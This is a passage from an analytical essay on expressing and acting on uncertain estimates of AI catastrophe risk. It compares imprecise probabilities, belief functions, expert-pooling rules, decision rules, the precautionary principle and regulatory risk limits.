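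|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 51% | 62% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 7% | 49% | 0.18% |

The estimates in the last column come from Bayes' rule, and they fall because each quiet decade is evidence for the lower rate. Someone certain of 12.6% would still give 12.6% after twenty quiet decades. Both effects depend on one rate holding throughout. If a new rate were drawn at random every decade, only the mean would matter again, and the chance of surviving five decades would be 51%.

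The range also affects how much research is worth. Suppose a government can halve the chance of losing 1,000 units of something it values, at a cost of 60 units. With a mean risk of 12.55%, the measure saves about 63 units on average, barely more than it costs. If research could first reveal which rate is true, the government would adopt the measure only at 25%, where it saves 125 units on average. Its average gain would rise from about 3 units to about 33, so it should pay up to about 30 units for the research, whereas a government already certain that the risk was 12.55% should pay nothing.

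### Sets of probabilities

The insurer gave equal odds to its two rates, but many people could not defend even that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that judgement cannot attach a number to the probability of every argument. His successors describe a person's opinion as a set of probability functions. The chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that each claim then has a lowest and a highest probability in the set, which philosophers call its lower and upper envelopes.

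If a woman's lower and upper envelopes for an event are 0.1% and 25%, she will pay up to £1 for a ticket that returns £1,000 if the event happens, and she will sell such a ticket for £250 or more. At prices between £1 and £250, she may refuse to buy or sell.

Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, accuses Bayesians of confusing indeterminate credences with imprecisely measured ones. An expert who answers "5% to 10%" in a survey could have either. She may have a definite credence that she cannot measure accurately by introspection, in which case more careful questioning could narrow her answer. Or she may have no definite credence because her evidence doesn't support one, and more questioning would only push her into inventing a number.

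Refusing to trade can mean giving up a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined someone who is offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But if her probabilities for the claim run from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value at some of those probabilities, so she may refuse both. She could make a rule of accepting the second bet whenever she has accepted the first, but Elga replies that her earlier choice should not change what the second bet is worth to her.

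Evidence can also be slow to narrow a set of probabilities. If each function in the set assigns probability 1 to a single rate, somewhere between 0.1% and 25%, twenty decades without a catastrophe don't change the range. She could narrow it by dropping the functions that made those decades very improbable, but she would then have to choose a cutoff.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends a different way to express ignorance about AI. The brief uses belief functions, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1960s and 1970s.

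Lohn's first example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures the evidence for a claim. Your Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against the claim. Here it is 4/6, because you know that two sides are blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

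For AI, Lohn would replace a single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. To get back to a probability, he uses

p = C/(C + N).

The concerned group's 25% could then come from the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert with the first triplet has strong evidence and thinks it mostly favours safety. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, so her Belief in catastrophe is 0.1% but its Plausibility is 99.7%. A minister who heard only "25%" from each could not tell them apart.

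Lohn shows that the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for all three numbers, but [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group would give their published probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. The groups would then differ only on the evidence against catastrophe and on how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this is the real explanation, because the concerned group also gave positive reasons for expecting a catastrophe.

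### Turning a triplet back into a probability

The formula C/(C + N) breaks down when there is no evidence on one side. Lohn suggests that some experts who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which is modest evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and substantial ignorance. The formula converts that to 0.25/0.25, or 100%. It would also give 100% for [0.001, 0, 0.999], where there is hardly any evidence.

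Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, has a rule that avoids this. He divides the ignorance equally among the possible answers, so with two answers

p = C + I/2.

For [0.25, 0, 0.75] this gives 62.5%. Smets derives the rule from an example in which you buy a drink for a visitor. A coin toss will decide which of two friends comes, and you have beliefs about what each likes. Converting your beliefs about each friend into probabilities and then averaging them should give the same result as averaging your beliefs first and then converting. Smets (2005) calls this requirement unavoidable for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. Given two minor conditions, only equal division satisfies it.

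Under this rule, complete ignorance becomes 50% only if there are two possible answers. If the analyst lists "extinction", "a lesser catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", complete ignorance gives a two-thirds chance of some catastrophe. Smets accepts this. In his example, a guard at a power plant gives one fault a probability of 1/2 when the manual lists two states of a circuit, and gives an equivalent fault 1/3 when it lists three. He thinks such numbers are for placing bets and don't represent what the guard believes. His position is consistent, but it would let an official change the probability of catastrophe by listing the possible outcomes differently.

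Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, treats a triplet as evidence to add to a prior. The analyst multiplies her prior odds of a catastrophe by

(C + I)/(N + I).

The table applies all three methods.

| Triplet | Lohn | Smets | Pearl, from a prior of 50% | Pearl, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.3% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 1.0% |
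| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% | 57% | 1.3% |

So the first two triplets share a probability only under Lohn's formula. His footnote describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 50%, but the formula omits I. Pearl's method handles near-total ignorance best, because someone who has learned almost nothing keeps almost exactly the probability she started with. It also requires the prior that belief functions were supposed to make unnecessary.

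### Pooling two experts

Lohn next combines the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The result depends first on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant ignorance, each has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. Their combined evidence then fails to establish a catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails, so their joint Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%.

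If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to safety, and the other assigns 20% and 80%, their estimates partly conflict. Multiplying them gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety, and the remaining 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also tries treating each expert as only 30% reliable, which moves the other 70% of each expert's weight to ignorance.

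| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

So two people who say 15% and 20% can have a joint Belief of anything from 3% to 32%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure, which makes sense if both started at 50% and each then found separate evidence of safety. If they had instead started at 1%, each would have found evidence of danger, and combining their evidence by Bayes' rule would give 81%. Neither calculation suits experts who have read the same papers. For them, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a Belief of 5.2% in the 30%-reliable case.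 Without ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, which gives 17%.

Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI will cause no disaster, another is 99% sure that it will cause extinction, and each gives the remaining 1% to a disaster of moderate size. The moderate disaster is the only outcome that both consider possible, so the rule assigns it a probability of 100%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this kind of example famous with a case about two doctors and a brain tumour.

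### Pearl's objections

Pearl's deeper complaint is that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, whereas a person making a decision usually needs the probability that the claim is true. An engineer choosing which part of a circuit to replace cares which part is faulty, even if she can't prove it.

He illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin, so Paul's chance of winning is 50%. But Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he will win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, his Belief jumps to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would pay to hear the answer, although either answer would affect him in the same way. This violates the statistician Leonard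 Savage's sure-thing principle, that if you would make the same choice whatever an experiment showed, you should make it without running the experiment.

Smets's conversion solves the sandwich problem, since it gives Paul 50% before and after he hears the answer, but it doesn't solve Pearl's other puzzle. One of three prisoners is guilty, each with a probability of 1/3, and the first asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent. The jailer names the second. Nobody knows how the jailer would choose if the first prisoner were guilty, so the probability of the first prisoner's guilt could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 1/2. This leaves no gap between them, even though we still don't know how the jailer would choose, so a small gap doesn't show that the evidence is good.

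Belief functions also handle conditional estimates badly, which matters because so many estimates about AI are conditional. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall probability would have to lie between 2% and 10%. The usual way of expressing such estimates as belief functions multiplies the two numbers and gives a Belief of 0.2%, which is below that range. In Pearl's own example, the same method turns 90% and 70% into 63%.

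*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a reply to Pearl, accepts that his argument is correct under its assumptions but questions whether belief functions always need a meaning independent of how people use them. Smets blames most errors in the field on people applying Dempster's rules without checking that the rules fit.

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl adds in his next sentence that the available decision methods can't use this richness. He would use belief functions to record evidence and then convert it for use with a prior.

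Lohn admits several of these weaknesses. He calls it an important shortcoming that different combination rules can produce strange and varied results. He also says that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable, just as probabilities are, and that experts may be less accurate with them because they have had less practice. He aims to communicate risk better, and he suggests still asking experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those two questions are worth asking even if nobody combines the answers using Dempster's rule.

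### One choice under four rules

However an analyst expresses her ignorance, somebody eventually has to act. Take a cheaper version of the government's measure, which costs 1 unit and halves the chance of losing 1,000. If the chance is p, the measure saves 500p on average, so it pays for itself when p exceeds 0.2%. These are the expected losses at the two ends of the range:

| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 25% |
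|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 250 |
| Take the measure | 1.5 | 126 |

**Expected value** requires a single probability. The arithmetic mean of the two risks, 12.6%, gives a net gain of about 62 units, and the geometric mean of odds, 1.8%, gives about 8. Both averages favour the measure, so the dispute over how to average experts doesn't affect the decision here. The rule is least trustworthy when no evidence supports the probability. People can describe any number of disasters, and an official who turned complete ignorance into a probability of 50% would spend up to 250 units to halve the chance of each one she heard about.

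**Break-even analysis** requires knowing only whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. If every expert is on the same side of that line, their disagreement doesn't matter. Here the sceptics are below it and the concerned group is above it, so the official also has to judge how likely the concerned group is to be right. If she gives them even a 0.4% chance, the average risk reaches 0.2%. Whether their chance is that high is much easier to judge than the risk itself. The method is weaker when the other numbers are also guesses. If the measure reduces the risk by only one part in 200 instead of half, the break-even point rises from 0.2% to 20%. If the loss is 10,000 units instead of 1,000, it falls to 0.02%, and fat tails make the size of the loss particularly hard to know.

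**Maximin** chooses the option whose worst case is least bad, and in its simplest form it needs no probabilities. The worst case is a loss of 1,000 without the measure and 1,001 with it, because the catastrophe may happen anyway. Taken literally, maximin therefore rejects the measure to save 1 unit, even though the measure halves the risk of catastrophe. A more sensible version compares expected losses at the highest probability in the range. At 25%, these are 250 without the measure and 126 with it, so the official should take it. But under this rule she would also take it at a cost of 124 units, however weak the case for 25% was, and adding an expert with a higher estimate to the panel could raise the cost she would accept.

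**Minimax regret** means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. If the official takes the measure and the risk is 0.1%, her regret is half a unit. If she does nothing and the risk is 25%, her regret is 124 units, so under this rule she should take the measure. In this example the rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, so it also depends heavily on which extreme views she includes.

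Minimax regret also has a stranger fault, which is that adding an option she rejects can change her choice between the others. Suppose she could also release a new AI system at once. At a risk of 0.1%, the release would leave her 200 units better off than doing nothing, and at 25% it would leave her 300 units worse off than the measure. Her greatest possible regret is now 200 for doing nothing, 200.5 for the measure and 300 for the release, so under the rule she does nothing, although she would have chosen the measure without the third option.

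All four rules require judgement about probabilities. Break-even analysis usually requires the least, and it shows people exactly which disagreements would lead them to different decisions.

### Precaution against ruin

Some people think weighing costs and benefits is the wrong approach when everything could be lost. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* would require anyone who wants to do something that might cause severe public harm to show first, with near-certainty, that it is safe. Taleb and his co-authors limit this requirement to harm that is both systemic (it spreads instead of staying local) and irreversible, and would use ordinary risk management for everything else.

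"The Precautionary Principle," a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and others, exempts small amounts of nuclear power from the principle because the harm from an accident stays local and experts have studied it thoroughly. It does not exempt genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. By the same test, a warehouse robot would need only ordinary risk management, while an AI agent that copies itself across the world's networks might fall under the principle.

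Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when repeated. A one in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but after 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 46,000 it is 99%. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion follows only if the risks keep coming at the same level. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and each later one were half as large as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000.

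They also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. Like the dismal theorem, this argument proves too much, because a 1% chance of extinction and a 50% chance would both have infinite expected harm, leaving no reason to prefer the first.

Taleb and colleagues add that doubt is a reason for more caution, just as a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill should get off the plane while she can. They want evidence that something is harmless before people proceed, since evidence of ruin would come too late. This is a good answer to anyone who treats missing evidence of harm as permission. But whether doubt makes ruin more likely depends on what people are unsure about. If they are unsure how large the shocks will be, a ruinous shock becomes more likely. If they are unsure how often shocks will occur, and the mean rate stays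 the same, the odds of survival improve, as they did when the chance of getting through five decades rose from 51% to 62%.

Tetlock and colleagues object that precaution rests on unspoken probabilities, and their objection applies to the choice of which threats qualify. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. They add that a government can't pay to prevent every threat anybody mentions, so it has to set priorities. They also worry that hiding the probabilities makes it easier for demagogues to dominate the debate.

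Taleb and his co-authors offer a partial answer: analysts can often tell whether harm could spread through a system by studying how its parts connect, without calculating how likely the harm is. This separates a reactor accident from an epidemic but doesn't help with the collider, since a black hole that swallowed the Earth would be as systemic and irreversible as harm can be. To exempt the collider, they would have to put it among the risks they consider "practically of probability zero" because the planet has survived countless natural variations. That is a rough judgement about probability, so Tetlock's objection holds.

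Restricting a technology can carry extreme risks too. Taleb and colleagues describe pandemics as a source of existential risk. Suppose that a permanent ban on advanced AI would cut the chance of ruin from AI this century from 2% to 1%, but that without AI-designed vaccines the chance of ruin from a pandemic would rise from 0.5% to 2%. The ban would then raise the total chance of ruin from about 2.5% to about 3%. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the ban could lower the total. But no one can use the precautionary principle to choose between two possible ruins without estimating and comparing their probabilities.

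A defender could answer that the burden of proof belongs with whatever is new, because people have already survived without advanced AI. This is a fair argument for a short pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban. The world would keep changing in other ways, and if only cautious developers obeyed the ban, it could leave the most dangerous work to the least careful developers.

### Setting a numerical limit

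A regulator could fix an acceptable level of risk in advance to avoid repeating this argument for each new system. The flight-control software that Butler and Finelli studied had such a limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, supplies only part of such a limit for AI. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It describes the probability only in words, requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material", so two companies could interpret the requirement very differently and both believe they were obeying the law.

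If the regulator added a number, it would have to decide what the number applies to. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade, and a developer is 99% sure that its risk is 0.1% but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 25%. The mean is 0.35%, which is within the limit, but the upper end of the range is far above it. The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit covers each model or the whole industry. Fifty models that each carry an independent 0.1% risk have a combined risk of 4.9%.

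Checking compliance is harder still. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per year would take about three million years without a catastrophe. A developer could therefore meet the limit only by persuading the regulator to accept its own credence, and it would benefit from a low one. A limit on something that tests can count is easier to enforce. For example, a regulator could require fewer than one unsanctioned action per 1,000 runs, and a developer could show this with the same confidence by completing about 3,000 independent runs without one. But this limit would cover only behaviour in the test, so the regulator would still have to judge how likely that behaviour is to kill anyone.
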